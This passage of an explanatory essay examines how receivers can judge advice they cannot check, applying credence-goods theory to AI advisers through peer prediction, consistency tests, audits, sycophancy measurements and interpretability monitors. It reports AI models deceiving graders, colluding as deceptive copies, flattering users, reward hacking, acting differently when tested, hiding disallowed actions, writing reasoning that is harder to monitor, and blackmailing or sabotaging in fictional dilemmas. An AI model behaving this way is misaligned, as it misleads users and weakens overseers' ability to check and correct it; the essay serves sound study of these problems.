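Dulleck and colleagues contrast credence goods with *experience goods*, whose quality becomes clear to buyers after the purchase. They cite an earlier experiment in which Huck, Lünser and Tyran found that reputation made trade in experience goods more efficient. This suggests that reputation works better with clear feedback, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

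Buyers in the reputation condition had little chance to learn about any one seller. They met each of the four sellers about four times on average, and only about half of those meetings involved a large problem that the seller could undertreat. Standard theory predicts that reputation will have no effect here, because trust unravels backwards from the known last round. The experiment shows that reputation can still affect behaviour, but it is far too short to test the theorem. It offers some support for the idea of an honest type, since about 27% of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds when none of the three rules was in force.

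### Markets of language-model agents

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated this market with AI agents as buyers and sellers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They told some sellers to care only about their own payoff, some only about fairness between seller and buyer, and some only about the total payoff of both, and gave the rest no objective. Each condition had 15 markets of 16 rounds, and the sellers always competed.

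The table compares them with Dulleck and colleagues' human participants, for markets with competition but neither liability nor verifiability:

| Sellers | Gains achieved, no reputation | Gains achieved, reputation | Undertreatment, no reputation | Undertreatment, reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 13% | 14% | 73% | 64% |
| AI, no objective | 47% | 78% | 100% | 87% |
| AI, own payoff | 50% | 19% | 100% | 100% |
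| AI, fairness | 89% | 85% | 2% | 5% |
| AI, total payoff | 87% | 85% | 6% | 3% |

When sellers had no objective, being able to recognise them raised the four buyers' combined income over the 16 rounds from 103 to 184. When sellers cared only about their own payoff, it lowered the buyers' income from 160 to 55, even though they could have earned 102 by staying out of the market. With sellers who cared about fairness or the total payoff, undertreatment was already rare and reputation made little difference.

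AI buyers chose mainly on price and kept visiting cheap sellers after losing money. Although they had a written history of their own dealings, they did little to punish sellers who had cheated them. Sellers with no objective undertreated somewhat less when buyers could recognise them. The results for overcharging are less clear, because these sellers planned to overcharge slightly less often when recognisable, but overcharging in actual trades rose from 62% to 100%.

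Reputation did not always hurt buyers who faced selfish AI sellers. When buyers could also see which treatment they had received, reputation raised the market's total income from 158 to 201 with selfish sellers, and from 129 to 242 with sellers who had no objective. These results come from one model and one set of prompts, so other agents may respond differently. The comparison with humans is inexact because human sellers earned 1.6 in a round without customers, while AI sellers earned nothing.

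The AI sellers' instructions mattered far more than whether buyers could recognise the sellers. Sellers instructed to care only about their own payoff planned from the start to undertreat almost every large problem, so unlike the strategic type in the theory, they never built a reputation for honesty that they could later lose.

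## Substitutes for the missing truth

Without feedback, Pescetelli and Yeung's participants trusted advisers who agreed with them. Agreement is a poor guide when adviser and participant make the same mistakes. A more careful receiver can compare advisers with one another, look for contradictions in one adviser's answers, or spend resources investigating a few cases.

### Scoring one adviser against another

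Paying two advisers when they agree, as a way to reward honesty without knowing the truth, tempts anyone with an unusual finding to hide it. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed a remedy called *peer prediction*. To adapt the paper's example of the problem, suppose two analysts study the same fund, which is equally likely to be good or poor. Research on a good fund comes out favourable 85% of the time, and research on a poor one 45% of the time. An analyst with an unfavourable result should think the fund is probably poor, but should still see a 53.6% chance that the other analyst's result is favourable. If analysts were paid only for agreeing, this one would report a favourable result too.

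Under peer prediction, each analyst $i$ reports a result $r_i$, and the organiser works out what it implies about the other analyst's report $r_j$. The score is

$$\ln g(r_j\mid r_i)$$

where $g$ is the probability of $r_j$ if both analysts are honest. A favourable result implies a 71.2% chance that the other report is favourable, and an unfavourable one implies 53.6%. For the analyst with the unfavourable result, the expected scores are

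$$\text{honest: }0.536\ln0.536+0.464\ln0.464=-0.69$$

$$\text{lying: }0.536\ln0.712+0.464\ln0.288=-0.76$$

The logarithmic rule gives analysts their best expected score when their forecasts match what they believe. The organiser can add a constant to make the payments positive.

The calculation assumes that the other analyst is honest. If the other analyst always reports a favourable result, doing the same scores $\ln 0.712=-0.34$ every time, while reporting an unfavourable one scores −0.62. Both saying "favourable" whatever they find is therefore an equilibrium. This is babbling again, and it scores higher than honesty, which averages −0.63.

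Miller and colleagues suggest taking each adviser's payment from another adviser, which requires at least three advisers. The group's total payment is then always zero, so the advisers can't all gain by colluding, but nothing forces them to be honest. Choosing each adviser's peer at random after the reports are in makes it harder for smaller groups to collude.

A broker on commission needs a stronger incentive, which the organiser can provide by multiplying all the scores. The analyst loses only 0.07 by telling the lie above, so the organiser would have to multiply the scores by about 14.5 to outweigh a commission of 1. The gap between the best and worst scores would then be about 13 times the commission.

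Comparing advisers can also help a client learn who is honest. In the running example, a second adviser known to be honest serves as a check that is right 90% of the time. If the client trusts nobody in advance, three advisers are enough to estimate how accurate each one is. Write $a_i$ for adviser $i$'s accuracy and $A_{ij}$ for the rate at which advisers $i$ and $j$ agree. If their errors are independent,

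$$(2a_1-1)^2=\frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}$$

Two honest advisers agree 82% of the time, and each agrees with a strategic one 69% of the time. The client can use these rates to work out that the three advisers are right 90%, 90% and 74% of the time. But three advisers who reversed every signal would agree exactly as often as three honest ones, so the client has to assume that most advisers are right more often than chance.

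Advisers who share a source cause a worse problem. Suppose two of the three repeat the same newsletter, which is right 60% of the time, and the third is honest and right 90% of the time. The copyists always agree with each other, and each agrees with the honest adviser 58% of the time. The formula then gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for the copyists and 58% for the honest adviser.

### Answers more common than people expect

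Peer prediction requires an organiser who knows all the relevant probabilities. Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, avoids this by asking each person both for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer's score is

$$\ln\frac{\text{actual share of that answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

where the average is a geometric mean. A separate part of the score rewards accurate predictions. With a large group of honest analysts and the same probabilities as before, the answers score as follows:

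| Fund | Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Favourable | 85% | 68% | +0.22 |
| Good | Unfavourable | 15% | 31% | −0.73 |
| Poor | Favourable | 45% | 61% | −0.30 |
| Poor | Unfavourable | 55% | 37% | +0.38 |

An analyst with an unfavourable result thinks the fund is 79% likely to be poor, so the expected score is +0.15 for honesty and −0.19 for lying. People treat their own result as evidence about other people's results, so each expects their own answer to be more common than the group predicts.

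If everyone gives and predicts the same answer, both shares are 100% and everyone scores zero, so agreeing on an answer no longer scores better than telling the truth. The method needs many respondents with the same starting beliefs, so a client with one adviser can't use it. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 study in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest. But it rewards people for saying what they believe, so it can't correct a mistake they all share.

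### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tests a form of peer prediction on language models. A model called the expert estimates the probability of one model's answer to a question, then estimates it again after reading a different model's answer to the same question. The model whose answer the expert read receives the increase in log-probability as its score. A stock answer that every model always gives scores zero once the expert has learned to expect it.

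The tests used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, with the correct answers used only to judge the method. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters.

Qiu and colleagues also compared honest copies of a model with copies told to deceive. The honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. Small experts often did best. One with 360 million parameters gave a higher score to the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model on 80% of questions, while a 7-billion-parameter expert scoring copies of itself did so on only 53%. They explain that an expert that can't solve a problem has to rely on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its prediction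 more.

Their theorems cover a model that deceives alone. In one experiment with four copies of a model, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, the deceptive ones scored better. With a much smaller expert, honesty usually still scored better. The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method worked well in mathematics, where there are other ways to check an answer, but failed in some subjects where a substitute would be more useful.

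*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) describes a related method in which several models judge a generator's answers and earn rewards based on one another's judgements. The generator learns to match the majority, so it also learns any mistake that most of the judges share.

### Forecasting the other forecasters

Some questions resolve too late for an organiser to reward accurate forecasts, and others, such as how many deaths a different policy would have prevented, never resolve. Karger, Monrad and their co-authors designed *reciprocal scoring* for these questions. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two separate teams and pays each person by how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

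Forecasters who expect the other team to look for the truth should look for it too. But any answer that everyone expects is also an equilibrium, including a lazy guess of zero. Karger and colleagues show that lazy equilibria disappear in a simple version of the game if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the research and that careful research would lead everyone to the same answer.

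The method discourages forecasters from using information that the other team lacks. Large teams reduce this problem for public information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. Large teams can't help with the investment adviser in the running example, who is useful to the client because nobody else has seen the signal.

In an experiment with 1,284 people, participants forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, about three and a half weeks ahead. Some competed for prizes based on accuracy, some for prizes based on closeness to a panel of 17 proven forecasters, and some knew that nobody would score them. Errors are in standard deviations relative to the average in the unscored group, so lower is better:

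| Group | Median error, best guess | Median error, full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Unscored | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against the truth | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| The panel itself | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on best guesses and slightly worse on the full range. But participants were trying to match the answers of a panel that was competing for prizes based on the truth. On a question that never resolves, the panel would have no such incentive.

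A second study, in August 2020, was closer to the intended use. Two teams, each with about a dozen forecasters, estimated how 13 policies would change the number of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The teams' rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total deaths without any new policy, which could be checked against later data. The pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual number was about 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but deaths that year had reached 317,000 by the end of September. A reader could not have predicted these errors from the teams' agreement about policies, and nobody can check the policy estimates in the same way. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

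*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends reciprocal scoring for long-range forecasts of catastrophe. On these questions, forecasters may have little experience that would keep them from making the same mistake.

### Advice that contradicts itself

A client with a single adviser can ask related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. An adviser who gives a fund a 60% chance of beating the market and a 60% chance of not beating it must be wrong about at least one of them. If the adviser were willing to bet at those odds, the client could sell them two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the fund beats the market and the other paying $1 if it doesn't. The client would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 either way.

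Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this into a measure of inconsistency: the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts in a standard kind of market. If a model gives an event probability $p$ and its opposite probability $q$, the measure is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

This is zero when $p+q=1$. Answers of 50% and 60% give 0.01, which counts as a failure. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they give 0.06 because errors near certainty are more serious.

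Across ten rules of this kind, more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, partly because better models are better at both. The link was strongest for rules about conditional probability. However, a model could pass several of the tests by answering 50% to every question. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the test of opposites more than half the time. Paleka and colleagues then adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve their consistency on other rules or their accuracy.

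Newer models rarely make the simplest mistakes. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether five models rated two things happening together as more likely than one of them alone. In English, three models never did, and the other two did in 5% and 10% of cases. But all five failed 28% to 33% of cases in a test of whether their estimates moved steadily in the right direction as a "dose" increased.

In October 2026, *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven frontier models on a more demanding rule. If an adviser thinks an interest-rate cut is 50% likely, and that a fund has an 80% chance of paying off with a cut and a 40% chance without one, the adviser must put the fund's overall chance at 60%. The models had to infer hidden causes, like the rate cut in this example, from records, and each answered 1,590 prompts. The average gap between a model's direct answer and the one implied by its other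 answers was 0.08 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, the two most coherent models. Near 50%, that is about two and three percentage points. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. Nearly all the models passed simpler tests, so those tests no longer distinguish between them.

A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one or whether the adviser meant to mislead. Consistent answers prove even less, because an adviser who swapped two funds throughout, describing each as if it were the other, could pass every test. Repeating questions mainly catches careless liars. If the strategic adviser in the running example decided afresh each time whether to reverse a signal, asking about the same signal twice would produce different answers 32% of the time, but the answers would always match if the adviser kept a note of each lie.

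### Audits the adviser cannot foresee

A receiver can often pay to investigate whether advice was true, but can't afford to investigate every question. Suppose an adviser has made 200 recommendations, 40 of them dishonest, and the client investigates 30 chosen at random. If an investigation always exposes a lie, the chance of catching none of the 40 is less than one in a thousand. The adviser must not be able to predict the draw, because he would then be honest on those 30 and could lie on the rest.

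The lottery lets the client draw conclusions about the other 170 recommendations. The adviser settled every answer before the draw, so the 30 are a fair sample no matter which ones the adviser chose to lie in. If all 30 are honest, the client can be 95% confident that fewer than about a tenth of the 200 were lies. This conclusion doesn't extend to recommendations the adviser makes later, perhaps after learning how the audits work.

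The draw should cover advice not to invest as well as advice to invest. Telling the adviser the odds of an audit does no harm, as long as they can't predict which recommendations will be drawn. The client can therefore openly audit large recommendations more often, but must allow for this when estimating how common lies are. For example, each lie found among recommendations with a 5% chance of an audit represents about 20 lies.

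Miller and colleagues suggest calling in an outside expert when ratings look suspicious, as a university provost might review promotions from a department whose recommendations seem odd. This may catch more lies per audit than auditing ratings at random, but finding no lies this way wouldn't show that the unsuspicious ratings were honest.

Checking whether the investment paid off reveals only errors, which honest advisers also make. If the adviser's research notes are complete and genuine, auditing them can reveal whether the adviser reported what they saw. In the running example, an honest adviser needs about 57 checks against outcomes to raise their reputation from 50% to 99%, but only 21 clean audits of their notes. A strategic adviser would be caught at the fifth audit of their notes on average. Because these audits check honesty exactly, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson's theorem would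 no longer apply.

The value of an audit depends partly on whether it comes before or after the decision. For a client who gives the two types equal odds, learning the truth before acting would prevent a mistake in 18% of cases. If such an audit costs $500, it is worth buying when a mistake would cost more than about $2,800.

Audits after the decision are useful mainly as a deterrent. Suppose a lie earns the broker $1,000, a proven lie costs the broker $20,000, and an audit always detects a lie. A 5% chance of an audit is then enough to deter lying. At $500 per audit, this costs an average of $25 per recommendation. If one recommendation in ten would otherwise be a lie, the audits are worth paying for when a lie costs the client more than $250. If lying would earn the broker $10,000, the chance of an audit would have to be 50%.

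When audits deter a broker from lying, they stop finding anything and look like a waste of money. If the client then quietly stops auditing, lying becomes safe as soon as the broker notices. A contract that requires a fixed number of random audits avoids this problem.

### What each method can catch

The methods differ in what a bad result proves and in whether they can detect an error that every adviser makes:

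| Method | What a bad result shows | Errors that all advisers share |
|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction and truth serum | The adviser is out of line with the others, through a lie, an error or better information | Missed, and often rewarded |
| Reciprocal scoring | The forecast differs from the other team's | Missed, and often rewarded |
| Consistency checks | At least one answer is wrong | Missed if the answers fit together |
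| Audit of the outcome | The advice was wrong | Found, if the auditor can establish the truth |
| Audit of what the adviser knew | The adviser lied | Missed, because the advisers reported them honestly |

A receiver can combine the methods by using a few audits to test whether a score that is easier to obtain tracks the truth. Qiu and colleagues recommend something similar, choosing the expert model by trying several on tasks with known answers. Those tasks have to resemble the questions the receiver cares about. For example, a receiver who had tested peer prediction only on mathematics would have expected a strong positive correlation in general knowledge, where the correlation was negative.

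## AI advice on questions nobody checks

People who take advice from AI chatbots face a similar gap. A language model's public record is mostly scores on tests with known answers, but its users also ask about their health, jobs and marriages.

### A new adviser every few months

The theory's account of learning applies almost unchanged to AI advisers. Users don't know what type of adviser a model is, the evidence about its answers is noisy, and Bayes' rule determines how far that evidence should change their opinion. The client in the running example needed about 57 monthly checks to become 99% sure that an honest adviser was honest, but 57 users of the same model could collect that much evidence in a day if each checked one answer and they pooled the results.

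In practice, users see little of one another's outcomes, and they may not get the same advice. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a Princeton University research centre, says that audits of chatbots' political answers typically ignore what a chatbot remembers about each user. The researchers therefore had 160 ChatGPT users in five American states ask their own accounts the same election questions, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Asking twice in each setting helps separate the effect of memory from random variation between answers.

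Developers also replace their models every few months, and each new version is partly a new type. Suppose users are 99% sure that a model is honest and see an even chance that its successor has the same habits. If it doesn't, they would put the chance that it is honest at 50%. The formula for replacement then gives

$$0.5\times0.99+0.5\times0.5=0.745$$

and it would take about 44 more checks to bring the reputation back to 99%. Testers can run 44 checks on programming questions in minutes. But if the advice is about a pension, the developer will probably have withdrawn the version long before the first verdict arrives.

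The theory's account of incentives fits language models less well. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson's strategic adviser weighs the gain from lying today against the trust it would lose later. A language model need not do this. Its habits come from training, and a released version doesn't normally change because last month's advice turned out badly. In this respect it is more like the theory's committed types, which follow fixed rules. So the theorem gives no reason to expect that a particular version will start to exploit its users once they trust it.

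The company that trains the model is a better candidate for the patient player. It has a reputation to protect, it lasts through many versions of the model, and it decides what to reward in training. But if its customers can't tell good advice from pleasant advice, it has little commercial reason to spend money on making the advice good.

A model without long-run plans can still be an unreliable adviser. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) mentions AI systems' attempts to cover up actions their instructions disallowed. A model might also have learned to behave better when a question looks like a test. The limit on what a perfect record can prove about advisers who recognise the checked questions would then apply to the model too, because that limit depends only on the difference in behaviour, not the reason for it.

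### How much of the advice anyone can check

AI advice falls into four groups, depending on what the user can find out afterwards. A user can test code at once by running it, but may wait years to learn whether career or investment advice was good. Health and relationship advice is confounded, meaning that other causes also affect the outcome. A rash may clear up without treatment, and a couple may separate whatever the chatbot said. Users may never learn whether advice on moral questions or long-range strategy was right.

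Usage studies sort requests by subject, not by whether anyone can check the answer, so they show only roughly how large these groups are. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports newer data from OpenAI, which classified a million consumer requests a month. Help with programming, maths and data analysis fell from 13.5% of requests in July 2024 to 4.6% in September 2026, while practical guidance rose to 28.1%. Practical guidance includes how-to advice, which users can often test by trying it, and health questions, which are much harder to check.

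The 4.6% understates how much AI output people can check, because the data exclude business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) estimates that 82% to 89% of use of Microsoft's office chatbot is for work, compared with 27% for ChatGPT. Still, much work consists of judgement calls. According to Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026), making decisions accounts for 21.6% of Americans' work requests to ChatGPT, and requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year.

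The clearest figures on personal advice come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. After keeping one conversation per user, it found that about 6% were from people asking what they should do in their own lives. The subjects of those conversations fit the four groups roughly as follows:

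| What the user finds out | Example | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| The answer, at once | Code that must run | 4.6% of consumer ChatGPT requests, including maths and data analysis |
| The answer, late | Whether to change jobs or how to invest | 37% of personal guidance from Claude (career 26%, finance 11%) |
| An outcome with several possible causes | What to do about an illness or a partner | 39% of personal guidance from Claude (health 27%, relationships 12%) |
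| Nothing decisive | Whether an action is morally right | Part of the remaining 24%, which also covers law, parenting and personal development |

The second and third groups therefore each make up a little over 2% of Claude conversations. Other studies find larger shares because they define advice more broadly. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that Americans agreed to share, found that 10.2% were mainly about health. Another Rutgers report puts the figure at 22% because it also counts emotional support. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that when people treated ChatGPT as an adviser, the most common topics were health (20.8%) and finance (15.7%).

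Users often don't check answers even when they could. In the Rutgers panel, users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations and mentioned an outside source in only 0.36%. In 80% of disputes over an answer, the user relied mainly on an existing opinion. Some users may have looked things up without telling the chatbot, which the transcripts can't show. But people surveyed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) also said they didn't check answers consistently, although they cared about accuracy, especially in medical and legal matters.

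A chatbot's writing style can also discourage checking. In an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Users' trust may therefore not reflect a model's quality, because a developer can raise trust by changing the tone.

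### Training by correctness and by approval

Developers face the same limit before a model has any users. In *reinforcement learning*, a model answers a question, a grader scores its answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can check whether code passes a set of tests, or whether a maths answer matches the known solution. These scores depend on whether the answer is correct, although a model can sometimes pass the tests without doing what the user wanted, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

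No such test exists for advice to leave a job or forgive a friend. The developer has to ask people which answer they prefer or have another model judge, often a *preference model*, which learns from human ratings to predict which answer people would rate higher. Training then favours whatever the graders approve of, including answers they approve of by mistake.

A small calculation shows how the two kinds of score interact. Consider questions where the honest answer is unwelcome. Suppose candid answers are right 90% of the time and flattering ones 40%, while graders who can't check the answers approve 60% of the candid ones and 75% of the flattering ones. If a share $v$ of the training questions can be checked, the average scores are

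$$\text{candid: }0.9v+0.6(1-v)\qquad\text{flattering: }0.4v+0.75(1-v)$$

Candour scores higher once $v$ is above about 23%, so a modest share of checked questions could keep a model honest on all of them if training produces a single habit for checked and unchecked questions. But a programming task is very different from a question about a marriage, and a model can easily learn a different habit for each. Adding more programming tasks would then not make the marriage advice more honest. The strategic adviser who could recognise the checked questions also benefited from treating the two kinds differently, but here the pattern arises without anyone planning it.

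People can approve more of advice that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory. Participants whose model argued for the theory rated the model as more informative and more collaborative than the others did, and they came away trusting AI more. A developer who scored the model by those ratings would have rewarded the misleading conversations.

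In the same experiments, the misleading model became far less persuasive when its instructions allowed only accurate information, and later corrections reversed its effect. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. So users' preference for pleasant falsehoods doesn't have to end up in the model if the developer also trains for something else.

Human graders could use a second AI system to check the first, but they may then accept the second system's errors. In two experiments with 705 Americans, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that chatbots' fact-checks mostly helped people trust false headlines less and true ones more, largely regardless of the chatbot's politics. But people also changed their judgements when the fact-check was wrong or inconclusive.

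Models can also be poor graders because they tend to share the faults of the model they are grading. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a case of this while trying to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. They needed training examples in which a model turned down an unethical shortcut. Choosing examples by their preference-model score worked worse than asking another model to check that the shortcut had not been taken. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, had a poor sense of good behaviour in that setting.

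None of this measures how often graders approve wrong answers in an actual training run. To measure that, researchers would need questions whose answers they know but which look uncheckable to the graders.

### How often a deployed model flatters

One could expect approval-based training to produce flattery, or *sycophancy*, in which a model agrees too readily with the user. Anthropic measured this in the personal guidance conversations described above, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. By this measure, flattery appeared in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Because relationships are a common subject, they account for about a third of the flattery in the sample.

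In typical cases, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, or read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because the user hoped for it. Claude flattered in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of the rest. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and 15% of others, but at those rates the extra pushback would add only about half a percentage point of flattery. Most of the gap between 9% and 25% must have another cause, and the one-sided accounts are a likely one.

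Flattery at this rate makes agreement much less informative. Suppose a user is right half the time, and a candid adviser judges correctly 80% of the time. Agreement from that adviser should raise the user's confidence from 50% to 80%. If the adviser automatically agrees in a quarter of cases, agreement should raise it only to 68%. Disagreement is as informative as before and should lower the user's confidence to 20%, because flattery never produces disagreement. A user who wants to know whether they are right should therefore pay most attention when the chatbot objects.

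Anthropic then tried to reduce the problem. It wrote artificial relationship conversations based on the ways users had pushed back, had Claude produce two responses to each, and used another copy of Claude to grade them against the company's written principles. It tested the new version by having it continue real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user. Claude Opus 4.7 flattered about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and flattery also fell in other subjects. Anthropic notes that much else changed between the two versions, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training. Because the test conversations already contained flattery, the improvement may not be as large in ordinary ones.

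A user who had learned how much to discount Opus 4.6's agreement would have discounted Opus 4.7's too heavily. Newer models have since been released, so even these 2026 figures describe earlier models.

Nobody in this process learned whether the advice was good. One copy of Claude scored the training answers, another model measured the flattery, and staff checked a small sample of the grades. This can work for flattery, which a grader can often recognise in the transcript, but the transcript doesn't show when candid, sensible advice is mistaken. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts also can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked otherwise, and it suggests interviewing users afterwards to find out what happened.

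### Whether good behaviour carries over

If developers can't grade a model's advice on some questions, they have to hope that good behaviour learned elsewhere carries over. Kutasov and colleagues tested how far it does. In their main test, they put a model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague for a crime. They mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which could not have recognised the test because their original training took place before it was published. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

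Training the model on thousands of examples of an AI system behaving well in similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. However, training on near-copies of the test did not improve the model's results in separate audits covering a wider range of misbehaviour, so a developer who looked only at the test would have wrongly thought the problem solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

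Training on quite different material worked better. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. Although the model had no chance to blackmail anyone in these conversations, training on them reduced misbehaviour in the test as much as training on the near-copies had, with one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better in the audits. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, combined with stories about AI systems behaving well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

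The quality of the advice was crucial. In the last step of preparing the data, a model rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the principles. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, nearly as high as with no training. The method therefore still needed a judgment of what a good answer looked like, which in this case came from a model applying a document that people had written.

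An earlier failure at Anthropic shows that safe behaviour learned in one setting doesn't always carry over to another. When the company trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its training in safe behaviour used ordinary chats. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but it did not prepare the Claude 4 models to act safely when using software tools. Kutasov and colleagues later added descriptions of tools to some of the training chats, even though the model never needed the tools, and its behaviour in the test improved somewhat faster.

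Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report more encouraging results. They had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests can measure. They contrast these with tasks that are hard to supervise, where a flawed human judgement can let an error through.

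Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, was less hopeful in December 2026. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His assessment carries some weight because Anthropic had by then been using the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on its released models for months. It is also compatible with the experiments, in which the most direct kind of training had this narrow effect.

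Even the successful experiments show good behaviour carrying over only from one setting that researchers can grade to another. They can easily recognise blackmail in a transcript, or a lie when the truth is on file. The results make it more plausible that a model with good habits keeps them on questions nobody can grade, but they can't confirm it. They also provide little evidence about the kind of carry-over that matters most for chatbots with strong scores in mathematics and programming. Kutasov and colleagues got their results by teaching ethical reasoning directly, and did not test whether rewarding correct code makes a model more honest about anything else.

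### Reading the model instead of its record

Auditing a human adviser's research notes established honesty much faster than waiting for outcomes. A language model has no private notes, but the company that runs it has access to everything it computes while answering. If researchers could interpret those computations, they could compare what the model represents internally with what it writes, even on questions whose right answer nobody will ever know.

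For example, a model might internally represent that a user's business plan is weak while writing that it is excellent. An outside observer might need years of failed businesses to detect this habit. A reliable reading of the model's internal state would reveal it in a single conversation. Observers could use the same method on a new version the day it is released, without waiting for a track record.

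Some tools of this kind already exist. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that translates the activity in a model's middle layers into the concepts it represents. It recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, though they present the work as preliminary. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already checks its deployed models with monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text.

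Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. This check is getting worse, so the need for other checks is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

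Lindsey's team nevertheless thinks that its tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. It has also moved away from its earlier goal of fully explaining how a model works, which has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar move a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains. Unlike a complete explanation, which would have settled what a model was doing in any conversation, partial tools have error rates that someone has to measure.

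Researchers can measure a detector's error rates only on answers they already know to be honest or dishonest, such as lies they instructed a model to tell. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the dishonest answers in such a test and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. If it doesn't flag an answer, the odds that the answer is honest are multiplied by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. But if it catches only 20% of dishonest answers on moral or strategic questions, and still wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, the odds there are multiplied by only about 1.2, and nobody would notice the difference. The detector's excellent record on known lies may not carry over to these questions, just as an adviser's excellent record on checked questions may not carry over to unchecked ones. The detector has a slight advantage over the adviser because it has no stake in the outcome, but that changes if a developer starts rewarding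 models for passing it.

A lie detector may also miss flattery, because flattery doesn't always involve a lie. If training has rewarded a model for siding with the user, the model may represent the user as being in the right, and its answer will then match its internal state. An audit of a human adviser's notes would likewise miss flattery that the adviser believes.
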